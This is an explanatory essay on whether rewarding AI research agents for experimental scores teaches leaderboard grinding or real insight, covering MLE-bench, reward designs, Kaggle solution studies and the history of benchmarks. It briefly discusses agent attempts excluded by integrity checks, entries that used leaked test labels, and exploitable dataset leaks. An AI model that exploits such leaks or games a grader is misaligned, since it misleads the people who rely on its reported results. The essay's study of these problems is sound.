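# Leaderboard Grinding or Research Insight: What Rewards for Experimental Results Teach AI Research Agents

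## What is an experimental-outcome reward, and what is in dispute?

A research agent is a language model that proposes machine learning experiments, writes the code for them and runs it, usually over many steps. Most developers build one by giving an off-the-shelf model access to files and a computer. Some also train the model on the results of its experiments. A grader measures each result, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make whatever led to good results more likely. A measured result used this way is an experimental-outcome reward.

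People disagree about what a model learns from being rewarded for experimental results. Some well-known machine learning techniques raise almost any score a little, and competition entrants use them heavily. An agent could earn plenty of reward with them without ever forming a hypothesis about why something works or asking whether the problem was worth the effort, and critics expect this to happen. Defenders point to discoveries that came from trying to raise a score, and they blame failures on badly designed tasks.

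### From a task to a reward

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, released 2,029 Reddit comments, each with a community rule and a label for whether the comment broke it. Competitors had to predict the label for further comments, some of them under rules not in the first batch. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a simplified version of one agent's solution. The code measures how close each comment is in meaning to the rule and to four example comments, counts its web links, and feeds these numbers to a logistic regression, a formula that turns weighted inputs into a probability.

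The basic vocabulary of the field fits this one task (the tuning and ensembling examples are hypothetical):

| Term | Meaning | In the Reddit task |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples with known answers, from which a model sets its weights | The labelled comments that the regression fits |
| Validation data | Labelled data kept out of the fitting, for choosing between versions | All comments under one rule, set aside while the regression fits the rest |
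| Held-out test set | Data that neither fitting nor choosing has touched, for the final measurement | The further comments, whose labels the agent never sees |
| Hyperparameter tuning | Searching over settings that the method leaves open | Trying ten penalties on large weights and keeping the best on validation |
| Ensembling | Combining the predictions of several models to reduce error | Averaging the regression's probabilities with those of a decision-tree model |
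| Feature engineering | Building new input variables from the raw data | Counting the links in a comment |

*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's run as a repeated exchange. At each step, the model receives the task description, the list of tools and a record of everything it has done and observed so far. It then acts, normally by writing or revising code. The computer runs the code and adds the output, error message or intermediate score to the record. The run ends when the agent submits or runs out of steps, and a grader then scores the submission on hidden test data.

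Training adds a second loop around this one. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over the actions it can take. The policy attempts a task many times, the grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make actions from good attempts more probable and actions from bad ones less so. The updated policy then tries again.

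*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) uses the simplest form of the loop, in which each attempt is a single program. A small model with three billion parameters wrote solutions to a Kaggle task in batches of 128. A program that failed completely earned −10, each stage that ran (such as loading the data) added 0.1, and a valid solution earned its score on the test portion. Yang and colleagues evaluated the trained model with the same grader that had supplied the reward, so their test data were no longer strictly held out.

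*MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ties the reward to human results instead. Its agent runs many experiments per task and receives a reward after each. The reward is −1.0 for a crash that the agent caused, −0.6 for a run without a scorable submission, −0.4 for a valid submission short of a medal, 1.0 for a bronze or silver medal, and 2.0 for a gold medal. For valid submissions, the reward also goes up by 0.2 if the score rose since the last valid submission and down by 0.2 if it fell. The reward doesn't depend on how the agent reached the result, so a gold medal won by averaging twenty models gets the same reward as one won with a new idea about the data.

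Running these experiments is slow. Zhou and colleagues put the average execution time on a standard task at nearly 200 seconds, while the tests that grade ordinary software take seconds. Training repeats that wait at every step of every attempt. The team cut the average to less than 15 seconds by generating artificial tasks with only 50 to 200 examples each.

A score can also guide an agent without training it. In evolutionary search, a program collects ideas from a model, keeps those that score best and prompts the model for variants, without changing the model's weights. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same automatic system for running experiments in both search and training. They searched with frontier models but trained a smaller open one, so differences in the results may come from the models as well as the methods.

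### MLE-bench

Much of this research relies on past Kaggle competitions, and the usual benchmark is *MLE-bench*, a set of 75 released by OpenAI. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started from 5,673 completed competitions, dropped the community-run ones, and selected the 75 by hand from the remaining 586. They estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours for 22 of them, in two to ten hours for 38, and in more than ten hours for 15, excluding model training time. The 22 quickest form a "Lite" version that is cheaper to run.

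Kaggle often keeps its test labels private, so Chan and colleagues made new test sets from the public training data where they had to. In their main experiment, an agent has 24 hours per task. It can check that its submission file is valid but can't see its test score while it works, so it must rely on its own validation. At the end, the grader places the submission on the competition's old leaderboard and awards the medal that a human with that score would have won. In a contest with 1,000 teams or more, bronze means the top 10%, silver the top 5%, and gold roughly the first ten places plus 0.2% of the field. With fewer than 100 teams, bronze covers the top 40%. The main reported score is the share of attempts that win any medal.

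Such material is attractive for training because grading is automatic, each task has a single score that can be compared with human results, and thousands of old competitions are available. Yang and colleagues trained directly on 12 of the MLE-bench tasks. Du and colleagues converted 154 other competitions into training tasks, took 134 more from an existing collection, and reserved MLE-bench for the final measurement. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) call MLE-bench the standard testbed in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*.

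Scores have risen quickly. In October 2024, the best system won medals in 16.9% of competitions. It ran OpenAI's o1-preview model inside AIDE, a program that searches through a tree of candidate solutions. By February 2026, the leaderboard in OpenAI's *MLE-bench* code repository showed entries above 60%. Jin and colleagues report that the leaderboard has since paused new submissions because of doubts about fairness. Later figures come from separate papers, each with its own conventions. Two of these papers are *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system called Praxist, and *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026).

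| System | Date | Medal rate, all 75 tasks | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE with o1-preview (Chan and colleagues) | Oct 2024 | 16.9% | 24 hours, average of 16 runs |
| MLEvolve (OpenAI) | Feb 2026 | 61.3% | 12 hours, joint best entry without a leakage mark |
| Disarray (OpenAI) | Feb 2026 | 77.8% | 24 hours, entrants disclosed use of leaked test labels |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 (Li and colleagues) | Aug 2026 | 73.3% | One run, mostly 24 hours |
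| Praxist (Li and colleagues) | Aug 2026 | 80.0% | One run, mostly 24 hours, best graded attempt per task |
| Pro² Agent (Chen and colleagues) | Nov 2026 | 70.7% and 76.0% | 24 and 48 hours, one run each |

The rows are not a ranking. For Praxist, Li and colleagues report the attempt that scored highest with the official grader, after excluding attempts that failed an integrity check. An agent that can't see the hidden test score has to choose by validation score instead. On a 14-task subset, Brilliantov and colleagues found that the same runs won medals 55.7% of the time when the agent made the choice and 60.4% when the choice was based on the hidden test score. They also warn that published margins can be smaller than the spread between repeated runs of one system. OpenAI lists faults in eleven of the 75 competitions, four of which leak or nearly leak the answers.

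The table also contains little evidence about outcome rewards, because every system in it runs a general-purpose model that the system's builders did not train for the task. When Brilliantov and colleagues held the model and time budget fixed, four elaborate published systems did no better than one plain session with any of the frontier models. This suggests that much of the rise in scores since 2024 came from better models.

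### Grinding and insight

As a working definition, leaderboard grinding means raising a fixed score with known techniques (tuning, ensembling, feature tricks, longer training) without learning anything that holds beyond the task. A research insight is a hypothesis or method that comes with a tested explanation of why it works and holds beyond the setting that produced it. Choice of direction is separate from both and means deciding which question, dataset or measure to work on.

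These definitions leave many cases unclear. In the Reddit task, one agent might add the link count because counts often help, rerun the validation, and keep it if the score rises. Another might reason that advertisers want people to click, so links should predict violations of a rule against advertising but not of a rule against spoilers. Both agents write the same line of code, but only the second has made a prediction that could fail. A moderator of another forum would also learn something from the results of checking that prediction rule by rule.

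A new variable can also improve predictions for a reason that has nothing to do with the world. One MLE-bench task is to predict whether Reddit users who ask strangers for a free pizza will get one. The data includes the giver's username, which reveals whether the request succeeded. An agent that used this field could predict perfectly but would have learned only how someone assembled the dataset.

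Chen and colleagues had to build this distinction into software. In the first phase of a run, their agent names a suspected problem, proposes one change and predicts the gain. It keeps the change only if the score rises by at least that much. Tuning and ensembling come afterwards, when a reviewing program rejects any edit to the model, the algorithm or the representation of the data. This rule classifies the link count as science, though a Kaggle competitor might call it a trick. The rule also covers only half of the definition above, because a hypothesis passes by raising the score on the task that suggested it.

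### What "teach" can mean

Claims that rewards "teach" grinding, or insight, can mean three things, and they need different evidence.

The most modest possibility is that training makes a model's existing habits more frequent. This alone could raise scores a lot. Chan and colleagues found that o1-preview's medal rate rose from 16.9% with one attempt per task to 34.1% with the best of eight. If training made a typical attempt as good as the best of eight, the single-attempt medal rate would double, even though the untrained model could already have written every solution.

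A larger claim is that training creates a new ability, meaning that the trained model produces solutions the original model would not reach in any reasonable number of tries. To test this, an experimenter has to compare the trained model with the best of many samples from the original, not just with its average. Outcome rewards have difficulty creating new abilities because a model that never gets a program to work has no successes to reinforce. Yang and colleagues kept only tasks on which their model could already write a valid solution within 128 tries.

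Transfer means that skill gained on some tasks carries over to others. Yang and colleagues trained the model afresh for each task, so their results cannot show transfer. Du and colleagues tested for it by having their trained agent improve the program around a small fixed model that solves problems from a mathematics contest, then measuring accuracy on problems from other years. The untrained agent's program reached 23.3%, and the trained agent's reached 43.7%. But the agent's program already reached 38.1% after the first stage of training, in which the agent only imitated stronger models' runs and received no outcome reward.

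### The two theses

Critics object that an outcome reward measures whether a change worked, not why, so an agent gets no extra reward for finding out why. Standard techniques bring small, dependable gains on nearly every task, whereas most new hypotheses fail, so an agent trained to maximize reward will settle on standard techniques. Si and colleagues observed something similar when they trained a model on experimental results. The average quality of its ideas rose, but the quality of the best ones did not, and the model converged on a few ideas that were easy to implement.

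Critics also object to the tasks themselves. *FML-bench* (2025) argues that MLE-bench's emphasis on data pipelines, experiment management and submission formats may draw attention away from core machine learning understanding. Chan and colleagues concede that real AI research often lacks a clear problem statement, and that working out the data and the metric is part of the job. Kaggle tasks come with both already chosen. Critics say that reward can't improve an agent's choice of research direction if the agent never makes that choice during training.

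Defenders reply that the other available judges are worse. In earlier studies that Si and colleagues cite, research ideas from language models often looked convincing but proved ineffective when human researchers carried them out. A measured result does not improve because an idea is well written. Score-driven work has also produced real improvements. Si and colleagues' evolutionary search cut the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed quality from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, although the best human entry in the public contest on that problem took 2.1 minutes. By April 2026, AI agents were credited with four recent records in that contest, the nanoGPT speedrun, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

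On this view, a fixed score does not determine what kind of work people or agents do to raise it. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest in which more than 1,000 participants tried to lower one number, the prediction error of a language model that had to fit into 16 megabytes and train in ten minutes. The entries ranged from careful tuning to new modelling ideas. So if agents grind, defenders would look first at the tasks. Where averaging more models always helps, agents will average models. A tight limit on size or training time leaves little room for that, and grading a method on datasets the agent has never seen keeps it from gaining reward by exploiting one dataset's quirks. Under those conditions, an agent that has used up the standard techniques has to discover something new to get more reward.

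## What do winning Kaggle solutions consist of?

Since 2010, people have competed on Kaggle for scores that closely resemble the rewards developers now use to train research agents. If such rewards favour standard techniques over understanding, winning solutions should consist mostly of standard techniques. Several groups of researchers have examined these solutions, and one group rebuilt the data preparation from ten of them to measure what it added.

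### Public and private leaderboards

Kaggle splits a contest's test examples into a public and a private part and doesn't tell competitors which examples are in each. Competitors submit predictions for all of them. During the contest, Kaggle shows only the score on the public part, which ranks the teams on a public leaderboard. After the deadline, it reveals the private scores, which decide the winners.

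The sizes of the public and private parts vary a lot. In a speech recognition contest analysed in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019), the public part had 3,171 examples and the private part had 155,365. Hosts also limit how often a team can check its public score. *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (Miller, Arjunan et al., 2020) describes a contest to predict the energy use of 1,448 buildings, in which each team could submit twice a day and had to pick two entries for the final judging.

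Competitors use the public score to choose between versions of a solution, so the public part works as validation data and the private part as the held-out test set. Most strong competitors also keep back some of the training data as a validation set of their own. (Agents on MLE-bench have only this second kind of check.)

### What competitors mention and what they code

Kaggle encourages participants to post write-ups of their solutions after a contest. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) collected 4,419 of these, mostly from top-ranking teams, and used a language model to list every technology in them. The most frequent were EfficientNet (an image recognition network from Google), LightGBM (a library for gradient-boosted trees) and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training examples). Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors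 of those before it. Ensembling and cross-validation, which rotates the part of the training data kept back for checking, also ranked high.

The result looks like a list of standard techniques because counting frequent terms could hardly have produced anything else. An idea that one team had about one dataset has no common name, so it cannot rank high. Bönisch and Losaria also warn that mentioning a technique does not show that it helped, since teams often describe what failed.

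Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, studied code instead. They had a language model split 1,355 publicly shared scripts, from 28 contests held between 2010 and 2021, into steps and label each step "mechanistic" or "creative". A doubtful step counted as mechanistic if any data scientist with the same dataset, but no knowledge of the competition, would write it as a default first move. By this test, taking the logarithm of a variable is mechanistic, while extracting the title "Doctor" from a passenger's name as a clue to age and social status is creative.

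The average script contained 13.19 mechanistic steps and 0.94 creative ones. About three quarters of the creative steps were in data preparation and feature engineering, and fewer than a tenth were in tuning and ensembling. Within the same contest, competitors Kaggle classes as expert coders used 0.41 more creative steps than others but no more mechanistic steps.

Qiu and colleagues then related the steps to the final score, which in these contests was the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Among non-experts, each additional creative step was associated with an AUC 0.86 percentage points higher, and each additional mechanistic step with an increase of 0.05 points. The increase per step is about 17 times as large for creative steps, but mechanistic steps are 14 times as common. Taken at face value, the two kinds would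 therefore contribute similar amounts to a typical script, about 0.8 points from creative steps and 0.65 from mechanistic ones. These are associations, and people who write creative steps may also be better at everything else.

The labels are not very reliable. When a stronger language model rechecked the steps labelled "creative", it gave the same label to only 63.2% of them. It did not recheck the steps labelled "mechanistic", so any creative steps among those were missed. Most of the scripts also come from ordinary entrants, because only about 3% of entries had public code.

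Qiu and colleagues go through the first-place solution to a contest on predicting heart disease as an example. The winner trained many models on differently prepared versions of the data, kept those that improved the combination, and merged them with a simple linear formula. Qiu and colleagues label about half of the steps creative, a far higher share than in the average script.

Some of those labels fit the definition of research insight poorly. One "creative" step turned each digit of a measurement into a separate input. The last digit of a blood pressure reading has no plausible effect on the heart, though it may reflect how someone recorded or generated the data. The linear formula fits the definition better. The author chose it after finding that more flexible ways of merging the models overfitted, so the choice had a reason and a test behind it, although both concerned only this ensemble.

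Qiu and colleagues also present a mathematical model of contests, in which competition pushes weaker entrants to do more mechanistic work and stronger entrants to do more creative work as well. They can't test the effect of competition with their scripts, because all the scripts come from contests and there is no comparison with how the same people work outside them.

### How much each part adds

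Tschalzev, Marton and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Perspective on Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Tabular Data*, directly measured the contributions of data preparation, model type and tuning. They selected ten contests from 77 that used tabular data (rows and columns) and had at least 1,000 participants and a prize or other incentive. For each, they reimplemented the data preparation from one solution that had placed between first and 15th. They then trained seven types of model with and without that preparation, using default settings, 20 tuning trials or 100 tuning trials. Kaggle still scores late entries, so they could submit the predictions and see where each would have finished.

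A regression over 546 such results gives the average effect of each part. An entry with none of these parts placed near the middle of the field.

| Change | Average gain in leaderboard position (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Feature engineering taken from the expert solution | 20.1 |
| 100 tuning trials instead of default settings | 12.5 |
| 20 tuning trials instead of default settings | 8.5 |
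| Using the test inputs as well when building features | 8.0 |
| Choosing another model type over CatBoost, a strong default | about 0 |

So feature engineering moved an entry past another fifth of the field, and tuning past another eighth. The difference is larger near the top. With every part included and the best model for each contest, entries finished on average in the top 1.6%. Without feature engineering, they finished only in the top 14.5%. Miller and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the energy contest, where the most accurate entries were large ensembles of mostly gradient-boosted trees and data preparation was a key difference between entries.

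The table omits ensembling because every model in the experiment was already an ensemble, averaging copies trained on different parts of the data. The closest thing to a measurement of its effect comes from AutoGluon, which automatically combines many types of model. Tschalzev and colleagues credit ensembling with the final improvement, from the top 1.6% into the top 1%. Their selection of contests probably understates its importance, since they left out two where the expert solution was mainly heavy ensembling that they could not reproduce.

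Leaderboard positions also make small improvements look big. In a contest to predict customer satisfaction at the bank Santander, XGBoost (another library for gradient-boosted trees) beat 46.6% of teams with default settings and 97.5% with everything added, but its AUC rose only from 0.8239 to 0.8273. An improvement that small may win a prize without mattering to a bank.

### Features built from test data

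Competitors receive the test inputs in advance, without the labels, and may use them. For example, they can create a variable for how common each category is by counting both the training and test rows. Six of the ten solutions that Tschalzev and colleagues rebuilt used the test inputs in a similar way. The next table shows the share of teams that the best single model would have beaten in those six contests, with AutoGluon for comparison.

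| Contest | Standard preparation | Expert features, training data only | Expert features, test inputs included | AutoGluon, test inputs included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon employee access | 95.3% | 93.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Otto product classification | 89.6% | 87.1% | 92.3% | 99.5% |
| Santander customer satisfaction | 94.5% | 95.3% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Santander customer transactions | 51.8% | 96.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
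| IEEE fraud detection | 66.2% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 43.2% |
| Porto Seguro safe drivers | 65.6% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 74.2% |

In the Amazon and Otto contests, the expert features improved the best result only when they were computed using the test inputs. Without those inputs, they made it slightly worse.

The most striking case is the Santander transactions contest, where the winners checked whether each value in the table was unique or also occurred in other rows, and if so with which labels. When built from the training data alone, these features barely helped six of the seven model types. XGBoost's AUC, for example, rose from 0.8980 to 0.8982. When the uniqueness check also covered the test rows, XGBoost's AUC rose to 0.9193, and the model moved from the middle of the field into the top 1%.

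Tschalzev and colleagues defend the practice for some real uses. For example, a shop that predicts each evening which of the day's orders will be returned has a batch of new cases and can retrain its model overnight. But the method needs many new cases at once, so a clinic that has to assess one patient at a time could not rely on it. An experimenter who treats these solutions as evidence of predictive skill would have to subtract the part of the gain that comes from seeing the test cases in advance.

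### Why averaging models pays

Ensembling can raise a score without any new idea about the data, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose m models predict the same quantity. Each model's errors average zero and have variance v, and the errors of any two models have correlation r. The error of the averaged prediction is the average of the m errors. Its variance is the sum of m variances (each v) and m(m − 1) covariances (each rv), divided by m²:

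[mv + m(m − 1)rv] / m² = v(r + (1 − r)/m)

With five models and r = 0.6, the bracket on the right is 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68, so averaging cuts the error variance by 32%. Twenty models cut it by 38%. No number of models can cut it by more than 40%, because averaging can't remove the error that all the models share. Making the models less alike reduces the variance more than adding models does. Five models with r = 0.3 cut it by 56%.

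This explains why the heart disease winner chose models by how much they improved the combination, rather than by their own scores. With well-chosen weights, adding a worse model still reduces the error whenever r is smaller than the better model's typical error divided by the worse model's. If the worse model's typical error is 10% larger, r must be below 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

The formula applies to squared errors in numerical predictions, and measures such as AUC follow it only loosely. Real competition models also tend to be very similar. *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2020) reports that in a contest on store sales at the drugstore chain Rossmann, averaging several XGBoost models improved on the best single one by around 5%. The contest used a root-mean-square error, for which the formula predicts a drop of about 5% when many equally good models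 are averaged with r = 0.9.

### The last few per cent in forecasting contests

Bojer and Meldgaard reviewed the top 25 places in six contests on forecasting sales, restaurant visits and web traffic. Ensembles won all six, which gives the critics some support. But in the contest on weekly sales at Walmart, one of the winner's models would have taken first place on its own. This model first removed noise from each department's sales by keeping only patterns shared across stores. It then separated the seasonal pattern from the trend and projected both forward.

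All of the top eight in that contest also shifted the calendar so that holidays fell in the same week each year. Apart from this, the third-place entry did little more than take a weighted average of the two closest weeks from the year before and adjust for growth and warm days. Its error was only 4% larger than the winner's.

Bojer and Meldgaard compared the errors of the first and 50th-place teams with those of simple forecasts, such as repeating the value from the same point in the previous season. In a contest to forecast grocery sales at the Ecuadorian retailer Corporación Favorita, the winner's error was 40% of the simple forecast's and the 50th team's was 41%. For restaurant visits, the figures were 73% and 75%. The gap was wider for Walmart's weekly sales, at 73% and 89%.

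In the closer contests, dozens of teams found nearly all of the available improvement, and the last one or two per cent decided who won. Ensembling reliably produces gains of that size. Such gains can greatly increase a reward based on rank or medals but would barely change one proportional to the error. Ensembling may therefore be common among winners more because of how Kaggle awards prizes than because of how much it improves forecasts.

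### Do competitors overfit to the public leaderboard?

A team that submits hundreds of versions and keeps the one with the best public score may end up with a solution that suits only the test examples used for that score. Roelofs and colleagues call this adaptive overfitting. They looked for it by comparing public and private scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each.

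Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting. In 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private accuracy was mostly within two percentage points, and public accuracy was higher about as often as it was lower. Five contests had larger gaps. One had not split its test data at random, and the other four had test sets that were tiny or drew on only seven people. Among the top 10% of submissions in the four largest contests, the difference was at most about one point, even though one of these contests had received 35,247 submissions. Statistical tests still showed more gaps than chance alone should produce, especially among the best entries, so mild overfitting probably occurs. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples as reasonable protection against it.

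Bönisch and Losaria report a larger average gap, 5 to 10%, but they measure it differently. They divide the absolute difference between each participant's public and private scores by the range of public scores. If public accuracies run from 50% to 90%, a shift of two points counts as 5%. The measure treats a team that improved on the private data the same as one that did worse, and a single very low public score can shrink the gap by widening the range. It shows roughly how far scores move but can't separate overfitting from luck.

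Changes in rank are even less reliable evidence of overfitting. When hundreds of teams have nearly the same score, chance in the choice of test examples can move a team far up or down the leaderboard even if no one has overfitted.

The large failures happened in contests where the private data came from a later period. In M5, a contest on forecasting Walmart's sales, many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by factors between 1.02 and 1.05, which improved their public scores. Sales had been higher in June than in May in each of the five previous years, but they didn't rise in June 2016. Some teams in the public top 100 fell sharply, while others who had left their forecasts alone climbed by 1,000 to 5,000 places. In a contest run by the trading firm Optiver, public scores became nearly perfect, while private scores, which depended on stock prices after the deadline, improved only slowly.

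This evidence is reassuring for research agents in that a higher score on a large test set usually means better predictions on new data from the same source. But random splits of one dataset can't show whether the method would work on data from other sources.

### Tricks and hypotheses

Published solutions are only a partial record of how winners think. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *MLBench*, searched for code from the top ten entries in 267 Kaggle contests and found it for 41. Bojer and Meldgaard found descriptions of only about 60 of the 150 solutions they wanted to review. A finished solution also seldom includes the ideas its author tried and dropped, or the reason for trying the ones that stayed. As with the link count in the Reddit task, the code alone doesn't show which kind of thinking produced it.

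"Feature engineering", the part with the largest measured gain, covers both tricks and hypotheses. In a contest run by Mercedes-Benz, entrants had to use each row's index number as an input to reach the top ranks, and that number can only reflect how someone assembled the table. The Otto solution added the output of general-purpose methods for grouping and compressing data, which require no hypothesis about products. The winners of the fraud contest noticed that once a customer in the training data had one fraudulent transaction, all of that customer's transactions carried the fraud label. This pattern is real and would help with new data labelled in the same way, but it is less informative about how fraud works elsewhere.

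Other features look more like research insights. In a contest to forecast restaurant visits, the test period included Golden Week, a cluster of Japanese holidays, and competitors had only one earlier Golden Week to learn from. Some of them reasoned that people eat out on a holiday as they do on a Saturday, so they relabelled each holiday as a Saturday, the day before as a Friday and the day after as a Monday. Several leading teams tested this after the contest and found that it generally improved their forecasts considerably, though the winning team hadn't used it.

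The Rossmann winner added a linear model to carry the trend forward, because decision trees can't continue a trend beyond the range of values in their training data. This is a limitation of the method, so the same reasoning applies to any series that keeps rising or falling.

Designing a validation set also means making a claim about how the test data will differ from the training data. In all six forecasting contests, successful teams held out a final stretch of the data as long as the period they had to predict. The Favorita winner used such a holdout to decide that old sales figures did more harm than good, and trained only on the latest one, three or five months. The choice of validation split may also explain AutoGluon's poor result in the fraud contest. Tschalzev and colleagues split the data by month to validate their single models, as the original winners had done, but let AutoGluon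 use its own procedure. They don't establish whether this caused the difference.

Some competition methods also carried over to new problems. The Favorita winner's ensemble included a neural network design that had placed sixth in the Wikipedia traffic contest. When competitors tried the same family of designs on restaurant visits, with less than a hundredth of the data, their results were about 2% worse than the winner's. Two ways of turning categories into numbers, counting how often each one occurs and taking the average outcome of its members, worked on enough datasets that CatBoost now does both automatically. In BNP Paribas Cardif's insurance claims contest, replacing categories with average outcomes raised XGBoost from beating 40% of teams to beating 99%, and CatBoost reached the top 2% without manual work.

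A competition can also produce knowledge that earns no points. Walmart once ran a contest on how storms and other extreme weather affect sales, and gave competitors detailed records of the actual weather. The winner reported that the weather data had barely improved the sales forecasts, and other leading entrants agreed. Outsiders know this only because the competitors chose to write it down.

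## Have leaderboards helped or hindered human machine learning research?

Kaggle contests last a few months and end with a prize. Academic researchers also compete on scores, but their contests can run for years, and the results influence publication, hiring and funding. They have competed this way for almost forty years, which makes it the closest precedent for training agents on experimental results.

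### The speech contests of 1987 and 1988

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces leaderboards to a funding crisis. For three decades, AI researchers had received large grants with little oversight and had split into camps that could not settle their disputes. In 1985, Allen Sears, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, proposed a speech recognition contest. Each team's program would transcribe recordings it had never processed. The most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to disclose its methods.

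Two teams entered the first contest, in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University used hand-written linguistic rules. BBN Technologies used a hidden Markov model, which estimates from recorded examples which words most probably produced a sequence of sounds. Such models had existed since the 1960s, and linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly. The next year, DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical model won by a wide margin.

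Counting correct words is a crude measure because it weights a trivial word the same as one that changes the meaning of the sentence. But it settled a question that researchers had argued about for years without resolving. Defenders of leaderboards most value the fact that a common score lets an unfashionable idea win even if the leading experts think little of it.

### What a small gain shows

Researchers in other fields of AI copied the contests, and a record score gradually became almost a requirement for publication at the main machine learning conferences. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes how researchers then often made several changes to a model at once and reported a better score without an ablation study, which removes the changes one at a time to find out which ones matter. Readers were left believing that all the changes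 were necessary, when sometimes a single one had produced the whole gain, or the researchers had only tuned their own model more carefully than the one they compared it with.

Their main example is from language modelling. Several papers had credited better scores to new, complicated network designs. Another group then tuned the older designs just as carefully, and the LSTM, a network hardly modified since 1997, scored best. The earlier scores were real, but the new designs did not explain them, and other researchers had spent time building on the wrong explanations. A fairer comparison on the same kind of score exposed the mistake, so the episode is evidence against careless comparisons more than against measurement.

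Chance can also produce false gains. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the same method scores differently each time. In *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, Trosten criticises the common habit of judging a new method by a single training run. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or 0.42 points. Two identical methods would differ by more than 0.4 points in about a third of such comparisons, and a researcher who tried a few variants would soon find an apparent improvement of that size. If each method's score were averaged over five runs, the standard deviation of the difference would fall to 0.19 points.

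Results also depend on the test set. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to rebuild ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by following its original procedure. The new version had different statistical properties, largely because small changes in the level of agreement required between human labellers produced very different datasets. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports that several versions of the Iris dataset, a table of flower measurements used for teaching and testing, circulated for years with different values, so published results on it may not be comparable.

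Even so, benchmark rankings have held up better than statisticians had reason to expect. Textbooks said to lock the test set away, but machine learning researchers put theirs online and reused them repeatedly. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", and that the reasons are still unclear. Roelofs and colleagues likewise found little overfitting on large test sets in the Kaggle data they examined. A big lead on a large benchmark is therefore decent evidence that a method predicts better, but a lead of a few tenths of a point from one run is very weak evidence.

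### Which scores reach the leaderboard

A leaderboard can also mislead if entrants decide which of their results appear on it. On Chatbot Arena, people type a question, compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these comparisons and found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing its Llama 4 models.

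Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. If 27 equally good models each receive a score with random error of the same size, the highest score will be on average about two standard errors above their true level. A company that tests only one model gets no such advantage. Private testing can also help a company find a version that really is better, but the score that led it to choose that version will still tend to be too high.

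Singh and colleagues also found unequal access to data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret this as overfitting to the Arena. Some of the gain could also be real improvement at answering the kind of question Arena users ask, which a company may legitimately want. Several members of the team worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and began the investigation after noticing that one of these models appeared in few comparisons.

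Singh and colleagues recommend two changes that don't require abandoning the leaderboard. The organisers would publish every score permanently and limit the number of private versions, for example to three.

### One approach for a whole field

Koch and Peterson make a broader criticism, which would apply even if every score were accurate. When publication depends on beating the record, the safest plan is to make a small change to the current best method. Over time, most researchers end up working on variations of one approach, a situation they call an "epistemic monoculture".

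Their main evidence is a count of publications from 1993 to 2018. In the 1990s and 2000s, several families of methods were popular at different times. Some were easier to interpret, and others needed less data or came with mathematical guarantees. After 2012, work on neural networks grew very quickly while work on the other families stayed roughly level, and so shrank as a share of the field. The standards of evidence also narrowed. Early papers often included learning curves, which show how accuracy rises with the number of training examples and so make it clear when a method learns well from little data. Tables of final accuracy have largely replaced these curves.

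A count of papers cannot show that this was a mistake. Researchers may have left the other methods because neural networks were better once data and computing power became plentiful. Koch and Peterson give several causes of the shift besides benchmarks, including graphics processors, which especially suited neural networks, and the budgets of Google and Facebook. They also decline to say whether a monoculture produces more or less knowledge than open-ended research. The earlier period, when researchers followed their own theories without common tests, ended in a collapse of funding.

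Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, proposes changing what the field counts as a contribution, so that a paper's value lies in an idea about how learning systems work. A paper's author would derive a "signature" from the idea, a pattern that should appear in real models if the idea is right, and design an experiment to look for it. One example is mixup, a technique that trains a network on blends of two data points, such as 70% of one photograph and 30% of another. If mixup works by making the network behave smoothly between data points, its output should change roughly in a straight line as the blend goes from one photograph to the other. An experimenter can check this on a small model without setting a record.

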